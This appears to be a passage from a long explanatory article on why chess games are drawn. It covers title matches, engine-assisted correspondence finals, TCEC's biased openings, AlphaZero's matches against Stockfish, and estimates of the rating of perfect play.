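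Incentives can also make draws rarer. Only the winner of a Candidates tournament goes on to play for the title, so second place is worth much less than first. In a hypothetical example, a player who must win in the last round to finish first can choose between two openings. The solid one gives a 10% chance of a win, 85% of a draw and 5% of a loss, for an expected score of 52.5%. The risky one gives 25%, 25% and 50%, for an expected score of only 37.5%. The player should choose the risky opening, because it raises the chance of winning the tournament from 10% to 25%. The chance of a draw then falls from 85% to 25%, although neither player's ability has changed.

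Similarly, in game 12 of the 2026 match, Gukesh was a point behind with three games left, pushed for a win and went wrong under time pressure. Players who are ahead don't always choose the safest strategy. In game 6, Sindarov led by a point and could have drawn by repeating moves, but he played on and won, IANS reported.

### What match records can show

A single match is a small sample. If every game had the same chance of a draw, eight draws in twelve games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 86%. With a true rate of 70%, two players would draw all twelve games in about one match in 72, so the 2018 result was unusual but does not require a much higher rate. A few decisive games can also be misleading. Black won three of the four in the 2026 match, but White wins clearly more often in large collections of elite games.

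The games in a match aren't independent either. In game 10 of the 2026 match, Gukesh met the Petroff Defence with a rare queen move meant to stop Black developing a bishop to f5. Two games later Sindarov changed the move order and got the bishop there, as Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 12* (2026) explains, and went on to win. Each player's assistants spend the rest days fixing problems from the last game. By the end of a match, the results partly reflect how well each side has adapted to one opponent, and a third player might have had quite different results against either.

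Pooling the matches since 1972 reduces the sampling error and gives 293 draws in 423 games, or 69%. The games span different generations of players and different match rules, so this average doesn't describe any particular pair.

If chess is a draw, every decisive game contains at least one move that turned a drawn position into a lost one. At least 130 of the 423 title games since 1972, or 31%, therefore contain such a mistake. In game 11 of 2026, for example, Sindarov lost a rook endgame that was objectively drawn, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 11* (2026). A drawn game may contain no such mistake, or it may contain two that cancelled out. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) reports that Gukesh briefly had a large advantage in game 10 but missed the best continuation, after which Sindarov got a slightly better position and couldn't use it either. The share of games with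 a mistake that changed the theoretical result is higher than 31% if some of the draws included missed wins, as the sixth game of 2018 did.

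## Draws in correspondence chess played with engines

In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, the draw rate has risen from about a quarter of games in the first world championship final to nearly all games today. The rate in over-the-board world title matches has hardly changed for half a century. Correspondence chess allows more thinking time than any other competitive form, so if long analysis with strong engines brings play close to perfection, its results should show this.

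### How correspondence players use engines

Players used to send their moves by post and now mostly enter them on a server. Under the rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, ICCF (2026), each player normally gets 50 days for every ten moves and can carry unused days forward, so forty moves can take 200 days per side. All the games of a tournament run at the same time. A world championship final usually has 17 players who each play one game against everyone else, for a total of 136 games, and lasts two or three years.

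Players may consult engines, books, game databases and endgame tables, but not other people, except teammates in team events. Under the rules, they also "must decide their own moves". In practice, the player chooses the opening, which of several similar moves to examine, and how long the engine should spend on each. A player can also follow a line much further than the engine would on its own, or aim for a position the engine may misjudge.

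### The world championship finals

The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) has counted the results of the first 32 finals. The table gives every fourth final up to the 28th and every final after that, with draw shares calculated from CCLA's counts. CCLA prints 90.9% for the 31st final, but 121 draws in 136 games is 89.0%. The counts for some early finals leave out a few lost games.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Decisive games | Draw share |
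|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 63 | 25.9% |
| 4th | 1962–65 | 78 | 33 | 45 | 42.3% |
| 8th | 1975–80 | 105 | 43 | 62 | 41.0% |
| 12th | 1984–90 | 101 | 44 | 57 | 43.6% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 62 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 34 | 67.6% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 35 | 74.3% |
| 28th | 2013–17 | 136 | 116 | 20 | 85.3% |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 136 | 123 | 13 | 90.4% |
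| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 9 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 15 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 17 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 10 | 92.6% |
| 34th (54% finished) | 2024– | about 57 of 105 | all | 0 | 100% |

Long thinking time alone doesn't explain the high draw rate. Players in the first fifteen finals also had days for each move, but they drew only 39% of their games, a far lower share than in over-the-board title matches. The comparison is imperfect because a final has more than a dozen players of unequal strength, while a title match pairs two of the very best. But the draw rate began to rise steeply with the 16th final, about when strong engines became widely available.

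White won 37% of the games in the first fifteen finals and Black won 24%. In the 27th to 31st finals, White won 8% and Black 2.5%, and White's overall score fell from 57% to 53%. This is further evidence that White's edge isn't enough to win.

The decisive games in the table include 12 that one player lost by default in the 23rd final, according to Chess Daily News' *Final standings*. These games are poor evidence of the quality of play, and without them the draw share rises from 63% to 69%.

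The dip in the 32nd final has a similar cause. The last-placed player lost 13 of 16 games, which accounts for most of the 17 decisive results. In the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a member checked a couple of these losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were level, so the player probably gave up the games for other reasons. The other 16 players drew at least 116 (97%) of their 120 games with one another.

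Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The other 126 games were draws. The ten players whose games against Dronov were unfinished received wins and shared the title, while the six who had already drawn with him finished half a point behind. The federation has since changed its rules so that adjudicators normally decide a dead player's unfinished games.

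The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players, because Tani couldn't find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. In August 2026, Tani wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" The draw rate among finished games may slightly overstate the final rate, since players can agree to a draw early but often need many more moves to win.

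Without the last-placed player's games in the 32nd final and the ten wins against Dronov, the last three finals had about 303 games, of which at most four were decisive, for a draw rate of almost 99%. At that rate, even a player who lost every decisive game would be less than 7 rating points below their opponents.

Winning scores have fallen accordingly. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th final with six wins and 11 points out of 16, according to ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*. Dronov won the 29th with three wins and 9.5 points, according to ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*. The ten champions of the 33rd each scored 8.5.

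### Shared engines and cautious play

Both players may have missed wins in some of these draws, because the finalists use much the same engines. Uski (2023) joked in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing in the final. Another member, Uri Blass, thought all the finalists checked their moves with Stockfish before sending them, though they didn't always play its first choice. If Stockfish wrongly scores a lost position as level, one player may enter it and the other may never look for the win.

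Suppose one player makes a single mistake that turns a draw into a loss in a share m of games, and the opponent exploits it with probability c. The share of decisive games is then m × c. If 1.3% of games are decisive and opponents exploit half of these mistakes, m is 2.6%. If shared blind spots reduce c to one in ten, m is 13%. The results give only the product m × c, so we can't determine from them which value of m is closer to the truth.

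Checking old finals for missed wins with later engines could help show whether the draws came from sound play. Any missed wins would be mistakes that both players and their engines had overlooked. Finding none would be better evidence of sound play than the draws themselves, although the newer engines might still miss some of the same wins as the older ones.

Caution probably explains some of the draws. In the 33rd final, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba drew in 15 moves after White's bishop and Black's queen began repeating moves, and both became joint champions. But one more win would have made any of the ten joint champions the sole champion, while a player who lost a game would have lost only a share of the title. If risky play had offered a realistic chance of winning, someone should have tried it. However, opponents can spend days analyzing a risky line with an engine,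 and they benefit if they refute it. The lack of wins therefore suggests more that players couldn't find a promising risk than that they didn't want to take one.

Regan conjectured that the best engines, given about two hours per game, would score at least 25% against any opponent. A correspondence player can spend longer than that on one move, so if the conjecture is true of the engines, it is very likely true of the best correspondence players. However, their draws with one another can't confirm it.

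### Ratings when nearly every game is drawn

The high number of draws caused problems for the federation's Elo ratings, and in 2021 it asked the Harvard statistician Mark Glickman to design a replacement. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, Glickman (2025) first measured how the chance of a draw depends on the players' strength, using 149,731 games that finished between 2016 and 2022. The players' ratings in these games probably differed by up to 50 points. The paper gives the difference as exactly 50, but that is implausible for so many games, and the analysis also adjusts for the size of the difference.

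The odds of a draw rose steadily with the average rating of the two players and levelled off slightly at the top. Top-rated players drew about 95% of their games with one another. In the 17,414 games Glickman used to check the new system, the draw rate was 47% when White was in the weakest third of players, 78% in the middle third and 87% in the strongest third, which starts at a rating of about 2380. Black could be of any strength in these games.

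Glickman's model first converts a rating R into a strength θ:

θ = (R − 1500) / 173.72.

It then gives each possible result of a game between players i and j a weight:

- Player i wins: exp(θ_i)
- Player j wins: exp(θ_j)
- Draw: exp(β0 + (1 + β1) × (θ_i + θ_j)/2)

The probability of a result is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. The number β0 sets how common draws are in general, and β1 sets how quickly they become more common as the players' average strength rises. The full model also has terms for White's advantage, but the federation's congress voted to leave them out.

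For two players of equal strength θ, the formula simplifies to

P(draw) = w / (2 + w), where w = exp(β0 + β1 × θ).

The values that best predicted later results were β0 = 0.353 and β1 = 0.570. For two players rated 1500, θ is 0 and w is 1.42, so the chance of a draw is 42%. For two players rated 2500, θ is 5.76 and w is about 38, so the chance is 95%.

The fitted formula also shows why Elo ratings stagnated. When a player rated 2500 meets one rated 2300, it gives the favourite a 6% chance of winning, a 92% chance of a draw and a 2% chance of losing, for an expected score of 52%. Elo's formula predicts 76%, which is impossible if more than 48% of the games are draws. If K is 10, the favourite loses 2.6 points for each draw. Favourites therefore lose points for results that are almost no evidence of their strength, and the leading ratings bunch together. After that, a player who improves still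 has few wins to raise their rating.

When players may use engines, a large rating gap can have little effect on results. In one small group from a recent event, shown in a table that ICCF published, six players rated between 1938 and 2410 drew all 15 games among themselves, while a seventh, rated 1525, lost to all six. Elo's formula gives the highest-rated player an expected score of 94% against the player rated 1938.

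The federation approved Glickman's system in 2022 and has used it since 2023, but it did not adopt the version that predicted results best. That version would have raised many players from 2400 or more to above 3000, and officials doubted that members would accept such high ratings. It also changed leading players' ratings too little after draws, which was one of the problems the federation wanted to solve. The adopted version assumes a draw rate of 60% between two players rated 1500 and 80% between two rated 2500. The assumed rate for top players is deliberately set below the real one, so that a draw still changes the ratings of unequal players.

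In the best-fitting version, the chance of a draw approaches 100% as ratings rise but never reaches it. Extending the curve gives 99% for two players rated about 3000 and 99.9% for two rated about 3700. Anyone using this curve to estimate a rating ceiling would therefore have to choose a cut-off, and that choice could move the estimate by hundreds of points.

### Attempts to separate the players

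The federation's usual tie-breaks don't separate tied players when almost every game is a draw. The first counts wins, the second gives more credit for results against high-scoring opponents, and the third uses the results of games between the tied players. The ten champions of the 33rd final were level on all three because each had beaten Dronov and drawn with everyone else.

Organisers may now use a tie-break that rewards players for predicting their opponents' moves. During a set part of the game, each player submits at least one conditional reply with every move and gets a point if the opponent plays the predicted move. If the game is drawn, the player who predicted better receives the tie-break credit. This can separate players who draw every game, but it measures how well they anticipate each other (and perhaps each other's engines) rather than how well they play.

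Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, has proposed a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, announced a test of the system in a correspondence tournament that began on 15 November 2025, with 13 strong players and 78 games. According to readers' comments on the article, a win is worth 5 points and a loss 0. In a draw, a player with extra material at the end gets 3 points and the opponent 1, but each gets 2 if neither has extra material or the game ends before move 31. The test uses these points only to break ties.

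An endgame with a rook against a knight is normally a draw, so under ordinary scoring the extra material is worth nothing unless it leads to a win. Under Rutar's system, the players can agree a draw and score it 3–1. Rutar expects the system to make White's first move more valuable, which would make a 2–2 draw a success for Black and give White less reason to choose lifeless openings. The grandmaster Karsten Müller also expected fewer 2–2 draws than usual.

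One reader objected that extra material isn't always an advantage and that players would stop making sacrifices, which could produce even more draws. Another expected longer games, because a player a pawn down in a drawn endgame would have a reason to keep trying to regain it. Nickel expected the first results to take months, and none seem to have appeared.

Rutar's scoring gives players a new goal, so even if the test separates them, it won't show that any of them is further from perfect play in ordinary chess. Someone who never loses a drawn position could still finish most games with less material and score 1–3. Nobody knows whether best play under these rules leads to 3–1 or 2–2.

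Banning engines would be a more direct way to bring back decisive games, but it would be hard to enforce when people play from home. The federation's Rules Committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support (Doren, 2025, *Report of the Rules Director*). The federation is also trying prescribed openings like those engine tournaments use to avoid draws, according to posts in *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025).

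## Draws between engines and the openings chosen to prevent them

Engine tournaments have prescribed the openings for years, so their draw rates are not a reliable measure of how close the engines are to perfect play. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known of these events, 78% of the games in season 20 were draws, but only 47% in season 27, four years later. Engines became stronger throughout this period, but the draw rate fell, mainly because the organisers chose openings that gave one side a larger advantage.

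Each final in the table had 100 games. Most of the figures come from Chessdom's *stockfish claims its 19th tcec title defeating reckless in the superfinal*, which lists the finals Stockfish won. Leela Chess Zero won season 17. *Season 10, superfinal stats* (2017) gives the figure for season 10.

| Season | Ended | Finalists | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2016 | Stockfish–Houdini | 75% |
| 10 | 2017 | Houdini–Komodo | 76% |
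| 14 | 2019 | Stockfish–Leela | 81% |
| 16 | 2019 | Stockfish–AllieStein | 81% |
| 17 | 2020 | Leela–Stockfish | 71% |
| 18 | 2020 | Stockfish–Leela | 61% |
| 19 | 2020 | Stockfish–Leela | 73% |
| 20 | 2021 | Stockfish–Leela | 78% |
| 21 | 2021 | Stockfish–Leela | 74% |
| 22 | 2022 | Stockfish–KomodoDragon | 63% |
| 23 | 2022 | Stockfish–Leela | 63% |
| 24 | 2023 | Stockfish–Leela | 64% |
| 25 | 2023 | Stockfish–Leela | 50% |
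| 26 | 2024 | Stockfish–Leela | 52% |
| 27 | 2025 | Stockfish–Leela | 47% |
| 28 | 2025 | Stockfish–Leela | 43% |
| 29 | 2026 | Stockfish–Reckless | 36% |

The draw rate of a single final has a standard error of four or five percentage points, and a weaker opponent also lowers it, so the smaller changes between finals mean little. The fall from 78% to 36% is far too large to be due to chance.

### How the organisers choose an opening

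According to TCEC's FAQ, closely matched top engines draw nearly 90% of their games at long time limits if the openings favour neither side. With 95 draws in 100 games, an engine could take the title by winning three games and losting two, which is little better than a coin toss. The organisers therefore use biased openings, which are prescribed positions that favour one side. The lowest leagues don't need them, because the engines there differ more in strength and play at shorter time limits. The stated aim for the final was a draw rate between 65% and 80%, but the rates in the last five finals were all well below that.

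Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes how Jeroen Noomen, who has picked the openings for the final since season 9, chose the 50 for season 28. Noomen took candidate lines from the games of well-known grandmasters and from a public collection of unbalanced openings. A helper's script ran hundreds of these lines through Stockfish and Leela for seven to ten minutes each, on a computer running 512 search threads. Noomen then preferred lines that ended with a score near 1.00, "on the edge of a win and a draw", and for which the two engines gave different continuations. Most of the chosen lines had scores between 0.90 and 1.10, and the average length was about eight moves. Two of the 50 favoured Black.

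An advantage of one pawn can come from more space or a safer king rather than an extra pawn. At a score near 1.00, the engines can't easily tell a won position from a drawn one. Either engine would usually draw from a level position and would win if it were three pawns ahead. Between these extremes, a small difference in skill can change the result.

The evaluation scale can change between versions of an engine. Stefan Pohl, who compiled the public collection, notes that version 3.3 of the engine KomodoDragon scores positions about 0.25 lower than version 2.6 did. The mildest set in the collection therefore starts at +0.85 in the 2024 edition, compared with +1.10 in 2022.

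Season 20 shows the effect of bias within a single match, because Noomen arranged the openings from least to most biased. According to *Season 20 superfinal statistics* (2021), 28 of the first 30 games were draws. The running scores imply 32 draws in the next 40 games and 18 in the last 30. The draw rate fell from 93% to 80% and then to 60%, with the same two engines on the same hardware. Each engine had five wins after 70 games, but Stockfish won nine of the last 30 and lost three.

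The only two decisive games among the first 30 came from one opening, which both engines won with White. Sadler explains in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that the opening got into the supposedly balanced part of the match because Stockfish's score shows White's advantage only after a very deep search. Until then, Stockfish evaluates Black's position as perfectly defensible, so a level score from it does not always mean that a position is drawn. DeepMind's AlphaZero had given White an expected score of 77% in the same line.

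### Game pairs

The two engines play each biased opening twice, with colours reversed, so that both get the better side. These two games form a game pair. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes the last ten games of season 28, which include most of the possible results. In games 91 and 92, Leela drew with White from a line of the Old Benoni, then lost with Black from the same position, so Stockfish won the pair 1.5–0.5. Leela won the next pair in the same way, from a French Defence. Games 95 and 96 were both draws. In games 97 and 98 each engine won with White, and the pair ended 1–1.

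When each engine wins one game of a pair, the result gives no more evidence of which is better than two draws would. If the opening was a forced win for White, two perfect players would get the same result, and so would two poor players who could both convert a large advantage. Openings that are too biased therefore fail to separate the engines, as do openings that are too balanced. In the league that led to the season 20 final, Leela won 24 of its 28 games with White and Stockfish won 22, and Sadler thought the openings had made White's task too easy.

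Stockfish won the season 28 final with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. The match summary mentions five pairs that Leela won and one that Stockfish won 2–0, and from this one can work out the rest:

| Result of the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Stockfish won the pair | 19 |
| Leela won the pair | 5 |
| One win each | 16 |
| Two draws | 10 |

The 43% draw rate makes the engines look further apart than they were, because 32 of the 57 decisive games cancelled each other out and 26 of the 50 pairs were level.

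The pairs also give a minimum number of serious mistakes. A perfect player never loses a pair, whatever the true value of the opening, because it always scores at least 50% when the players swap colours. An engine that loses a pair must therefore have made at least one move that worsened the result it could force, unless the organisers stopped a game as a draw while one side still had a win. Leela made such a mistake in at least 19 of the 50 pairs and Stockfish in at least five. Leela lost one game on time in a drawn position, but it also lost the other game of that pair, so a draw would not have saved the pair.

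This is direct evidence that the best engines of 2025 were not perfect, but the mistakes came in positions selected for being hard to judge. TCEC says that few engines would enter most of these positions voluntarily. The same engines may make far fewer mistakes when they can choose their own openings.

### Games from the normal starting position

Long matches from the normal starting position are rare, partly because they are repetitive. Many engines always play the same way in the same position. When TCEC let leading engines choose their own openings for 100 games, 88 of the games fell under five of the 500 codes that chess players use to classify openings. Such games provide much less information than the same number of games from different positions.

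In the most famous engine match from the normal starting position, played in 2017, AlphaZero faced Stockfish 8 over 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself. It won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, according to Klein in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. It won 25 of its 50 games with White but only three with Black. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

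Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of the engine's original authors, listed several problems in a statement quoted by Pineta in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish normally spends extra time on critical moves, which it could not do with a fixed minute per move. The version was a year old, ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory for its hash table, where an engine stores the positions it has already examined. A participant in the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that at 70 million positions per second and 10 bytes per entry, Stockfish was writing 700 megabytes per second into a one-gigabyte table. It would have overwritten most of its stored positions many times during each move.

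Another objection was that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves, while AlphaZero had in effect built its own during training, as Larry Kaufman pointed out. Hikaru Nakamura didn't think a book would have changed the winner, but he found the margin implausible: "God himself could not beat Stockfish 75 percent of the time with White". AlphaZero had won 25 games and drawn 25 with White, a score of 75%.

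DeepMind answered most of these complaints with a longer match, published in 2018. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish now had the settings from a TCEC final, with 44 threads on 44 cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table, endgame tables, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six, so 84% were draws. Its score of 57% corresponds to a lead of about 52 rating points, roughly half the earlier figure. The critics were right about the margin, though the longer thinking time may account for part of the change.

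*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), by researchers at DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, also reports draw rates for ordinary chess games that AlphaZero played against itself. About 88% were draws when the program had one second per move, and about 98% when it had one minute. The higher rate is close to that of recent correspondence finals, and the increase fits the idea that more thinking time brings play closer to an error-free draw.

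Two copies of one program share even more blind spots than correspondence players do. Stockfish 8 topped the rating lists in 2016, yet AlphaZero beat it in 28 of 100 games at one minute per move. A program that much stronger than AlphaZero might beat it just as often, and games between two copies of AlphaZero wouldn't reveal that weakness.

### How draws compress rating gaps

Suppose the stronger of two engines wins three out of every four decisive games, whatever the draw rate. If 90% of their games are draws, it scores 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 17 rating points. If half are draws, it scores 62.5% and leads by 89 points. With no draws, it scores 75% and leads by 191.

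In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl tested how much this matters by playing Stockfish 16 against Torch 1 from different sets of openings. The thinking time was three minutes per game plus one second per move. The table shows the results of 1,000 games with each set, from Stockfish's side. The first two sets are balanced. The others contain eight-move openings from human games, grouped by KomodoDragon's score for White.

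| Openings | Wins | Draws | Losses | Draw rate | Stockfish's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, first set | 64 | 916 | 20 | 91.6% | 15 |
| Balanced, second set | 78 | 911 | 11 | 91.1% | 24 |
| +0.85 to +0.94 | 347 | 537 | 116 | 53.7% | 82 |
| +0.90 to +0.99 | 354 | 502 | 144 | 50.2% | 75 |
| +0.95 to +1.04 | 415 | 426 | 159 | 42.6% | 92 |
| +1.00 to +1.09 | 400 | 404 | 196 | 40.4% | 73 |
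| +1.05 to +1.14 | 430 | 329 | 241 | 32.9% | 67 |

Stockfish leads Torch by 15 to 24 points with balanced openings and by 67 to 92 with biased ones, although neither program changed. Biased openings also make the lead easier to detect. Assuming the games are independent, it would take roughly two to six times as many games with balanced openings as with the mildest biased set to be equally sure that Stockfish is stronger.

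The lead stops growing as the bias increases, because more pairs end 1–1. If Black never wins, and the stronger engine wins a share a of its White games while the weaker one wins a share b, the stronger engine's score is

E = 1/2 + (a − b)/4.

In the mildest biased set, a was about 69% and b about 23%, which gives the observed score of 61.5%. In the most biased set shown, a rose to 86%, but b more than doubled to 48%, so the difference between them shrank. For this reason, Pohl recommends openings that give a draw rate of 45% to 60%. However, using more biased openings seems to reduce the stronger engine's lead only slightly. In larger tests with 3,000 games per set, Stockfish's lead fell from 80 to 75 points as the draw rate dropped from 55% to 35%.

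The formula also shows that biased openings limit the rating lead an engine can have. Even if a were 100% and b were zero, the stronger engine would score only 75%, which is a lead of 191 points. It could exceed that only by winning with the worse side, which top engines almost never do against one another. *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)* (Pohl, 2026) reports 9,847 wins for White, 17,114 draws and 39 wins for Black in 27,000 games from biased openings, played with 30 minutes per game plus five seconds per move. In the same test, Stockfish 19 was 94 points above Stockfish 16, which came out in 2023. The gap would presumably be much smaller from balanced openings.

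Since August 2021, Stockfish's developers have used biased openings in the tests that decide which changes to the program to keep. Pohl (2021), in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected the switch to cut the draw rate in these tests from about 90% to about 50%. The developers knew that it would also favour changes that help in sharp positions, so recent rating gains may partly reflect better play in positions that rarely arise when the engine picks its own openings.

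Some users think the test openings have become too one-sided. In the discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, one of them reported a match between Stockfish and a copy limited to half as many positions per move. The match used 500 openings, with two games from each, and the full version won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122. In roughly a quarter of the openings, doubling the search was not enough to win the pair of games. A typical successful change to Stockfish gains only 0.5 to 2 rating points, so these openings are nearly useless for detecting it.

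### Ratings that ignore draws

Another way to undo the compression is to leave draws out of the calculation. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, imagined a form of chess in which players replay every drawn game until someone wins. Kaufman replied that such ratings are already called WILO, for wins and losses, and suggested, as a rule of thumb, doubling the rating gap from openings near the border between a win and a draw.

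For Stockfish 16 and Torch 1, doubling the gaps in the table gives between 134 and 184 points. Calculating directly from the wins and losses with balanced openings gives 202 points for the first set and 340 for the second. The rule gives the right order of magnitude, but it can't be checked closely because each of these last two figures depends on fewer than 90 decisive games and has a standard error of around 50 points.

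In the same thread, Ed Schröder, another engine programmer, posted a full rating list with the draws removed. Stockfish 12 was 286 points above Stockfish 11 on this list, compared with about 130 on ordinary engine scales. Stockfish 13, in first place, had won 1,157 of its 1,203 decisive games.

The season 28 final shows how far the choice of scoring alone can move a rating gap:

| Way of scoring the same 100 games | Result for Stockfish | Lead in rating points |
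|---|---|---|
| Every game, draws as half a point | 57.5 out of 100 | 53 |
| Decisive games only | 36 wins, 21 losses | 94 |
| Every pair, level pairs as half a point | 32 out of 50 | 100 |
| Decisive pairs only | 19 wins, 5 losses | 232 |

The rating gap between engines also depends on the program that calculates the ratings. A participant in *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* notes that BayesElo, which one group of testers uses, puts the top engines closer together than Ordo, which Pohl uses. On the group's list, which also uses milder openings, Stockfish 17.1 and Torch v2 were only 14 points apart.

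A finite rating for perfect play depends on how well today's engines play and, most of all, on the rule that a draw is worth half a point. If chess is a draw with perfect play and drawn games are not counted, a perfect player's record contains only wins, and its rating lead over any opponent it ever beats is infinite. Under the same rule, AlphaZero's 28 wins and no losses against Stockfish 8 in 2017 would give it an infinite lead.

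### Draws between deliberately weakened engines

The claim that stronger players draw more often usually comes from comparing different people or programs. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, tested it with a single program, Stockfish, at three strengths. When set to play at a chosen rating, Stockfish compares several candidate moves after a shallow search and adds a random bonus that can make it choose a weaker move. Both sides used the same setting in each game, with ten milliseconds per move.

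In October 2026, Flick and colleagues reported the results of 17,400 games. The draw rate rose from 1.1% at the lowest strength setting, a nominal rating of 1320, to 12.8% at 2000 and 16.2% at 2500. When White's first move was prescribed, White won 51% of games at the lowest setting and 42% at the highest. White's expected score fell only from about 53% to 52%, so additional draws account for most of the decline in its wins.

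The steady rise did not appear when Flick and colleagues repeated the experiment on a laptop, with a newly written program to run the games. In 1,800 games, the draw rate was 18.8% at the weakest setting, 12.7% at the middle one and 24.2% at the strongest. A rule that stopped games after 300 plies and counted them as draws may be part of the reason, but the middle setting still has the fewest draws without those games.

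The faster laptop may have let the engine search more positions in ten milliseconds, or the two programs may have handled the games differently. A third run used the second program on a cloud processor, and its results were within 4.2 percentage points of the laptop's. That suggests the program mattered more than the hardware, though the experiment can't separate their effects with certainty.

The settings don't form a single rating scale either. In direct matches, the 2000 setting won all 200 games against the lowest one. The 2500 setting scored 93.8% against the 2000 setting, a lead of about 470 points. On a single scale, the 2500 setting should almost never have lost to the lowest one, but it scored only 93.9% and lost 18 of 400 games. These losses were long, averaging 155 plies, and a random choice of move has more chances to ruin a long game.

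Uri Blass made a similar point about ordinary rating lists in the thread *Chess is a Draw* (2024). Faulty engines that sometimes play well and sometimes blunder badly will take points from strong engines and give them to weak ones, which narrows the rating gaps between all the others. Draw rates and rating gaps depend on the kind of mistakes players make as well as the number. Engines that err at random are poor substitutes for weaker players, so a curve fitted to them is unreliable for estimating how often perfect players would draw.

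## Rating estimates from draws, minimum scores and search depth

Estimates of the rating of perfect play based on game results or search depth range from about 3400 to almost 7000, and a cruder calculation gives an upper bound near 25,000. They differ mainly in their assumptions about games against a perfect opponent, which nobody can play.

### Minimum scores

The simplest estimates start from a player's known rating and an assumed draw rate against a perfect opponent. If the player loses every other game, the draw rate determines the perfect player's rating lead, as explained earlier. The table compares this lead under the usual formula and under the normal (bell-shaped) curve, which Elo originally used and FIDE's official conversion table still follows.

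| Share of games drawn | Lead, usual formula | Lead, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 36 |
| 50% | 191 | 191 |
| 10% | 512 | 465 |
| 2% | 798 | 658 |

The two curves agree when the players are closely matched and differ when they are not. Both convert an assumed draw rate into a rating ceiling, but the draw rate has to be chosen on other grounds.

Kenneth Regan has made several such estimates, with different assumptions. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), Regan assumed that a 2800 player such as Vladimir Kramnik could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent. Adding 798 points to 2800 gives 3598, so Regan concluded that perfect play has a rating below 3600. A few months earlier, in *Chess Knightmare and Turing’s Dream* (2012), Regan had made the same assumption about Viswanathan Anand, then rated 2791, and Boris Gelfand, rated 2727, and got ceilings of 3500 and 3400.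 These figures fit the normal curve, which gives 3449 and 3385. The usual formula gives 3589 and 3525, so the choice of curve alone changes the ceiling by 140 points.

The assumed draw rate matters more. Under the usual formula, each tenfold cut in a small draw share raises the ceiling by about 400 points. If Kramnik could draw only one game in 500, the ceiling would be 4000, and with one draw in 5,000 it would be 4400. Human results give no reason to assume one draw in 50 rather than one in 500. We can't measure the rate very precisely even against existing engines because, as *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, humans score too rarely against Stockfish to give it a rating on the human scale.

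Regan's later figures also conflict with the 2012 assumption. In notes for a University at Buffalo seminar, he puts computers four 200-point classes above the best humans. At that 800-point gap, the humans would draw about one game in fifty. If they could draw as often against a perfect player, today's engines could not improve their results against the best humans.

Regan's 2017 estimate instead starts from Stockfish's rating and assumes that the engine would score at least 10–15% against any strategy. *Truth From Zero?* used Stockfish's TCEC rating of 3226 and put the ceiling at 3500–3600. The usual formula gives 3527 for a 15% score and 3608 for 10%. Regan also described the assumption as drawing two or three games in every twenty. Without any wins, that is a score of only 5–7.5%, which puts the ceiling between 3662 and 3738. A score of 10–15% would take four to six draws.

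Regan also had to choose a starting rating. He considered TCEC's ratings closer to the human scale than those of CCRL, another group of testers, which rated a version of Stockfish above 3400. Starting from 3400, a score of 10–15% gives a ceiling of about 3700 to 3780.

Regan (2025) assumes that Stockfish 17 would score at least 25% against any strategy, which would put perfect play at most 191 points above the engine. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 17 at 3617 with long time limits and 3638 with very long ones, so the ceiling would be 3808 or 3829. Regan's own figure is "the 3800s", and the University at Buffalo notes give 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range.

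Between 2012 and 2025, the starting rating therefore rose by about 820 points as the baseline changed from a human champion to an engine, while the perfect player's assumed lead shrank by about 610. This raised the estimated ceiling by about 210 points. Stockfish 18 is already above the 2012 ceiling, at 3665 on the same index with very long time limits, but this doesn't refute the old estimate because the two numbers come from different rating pools.

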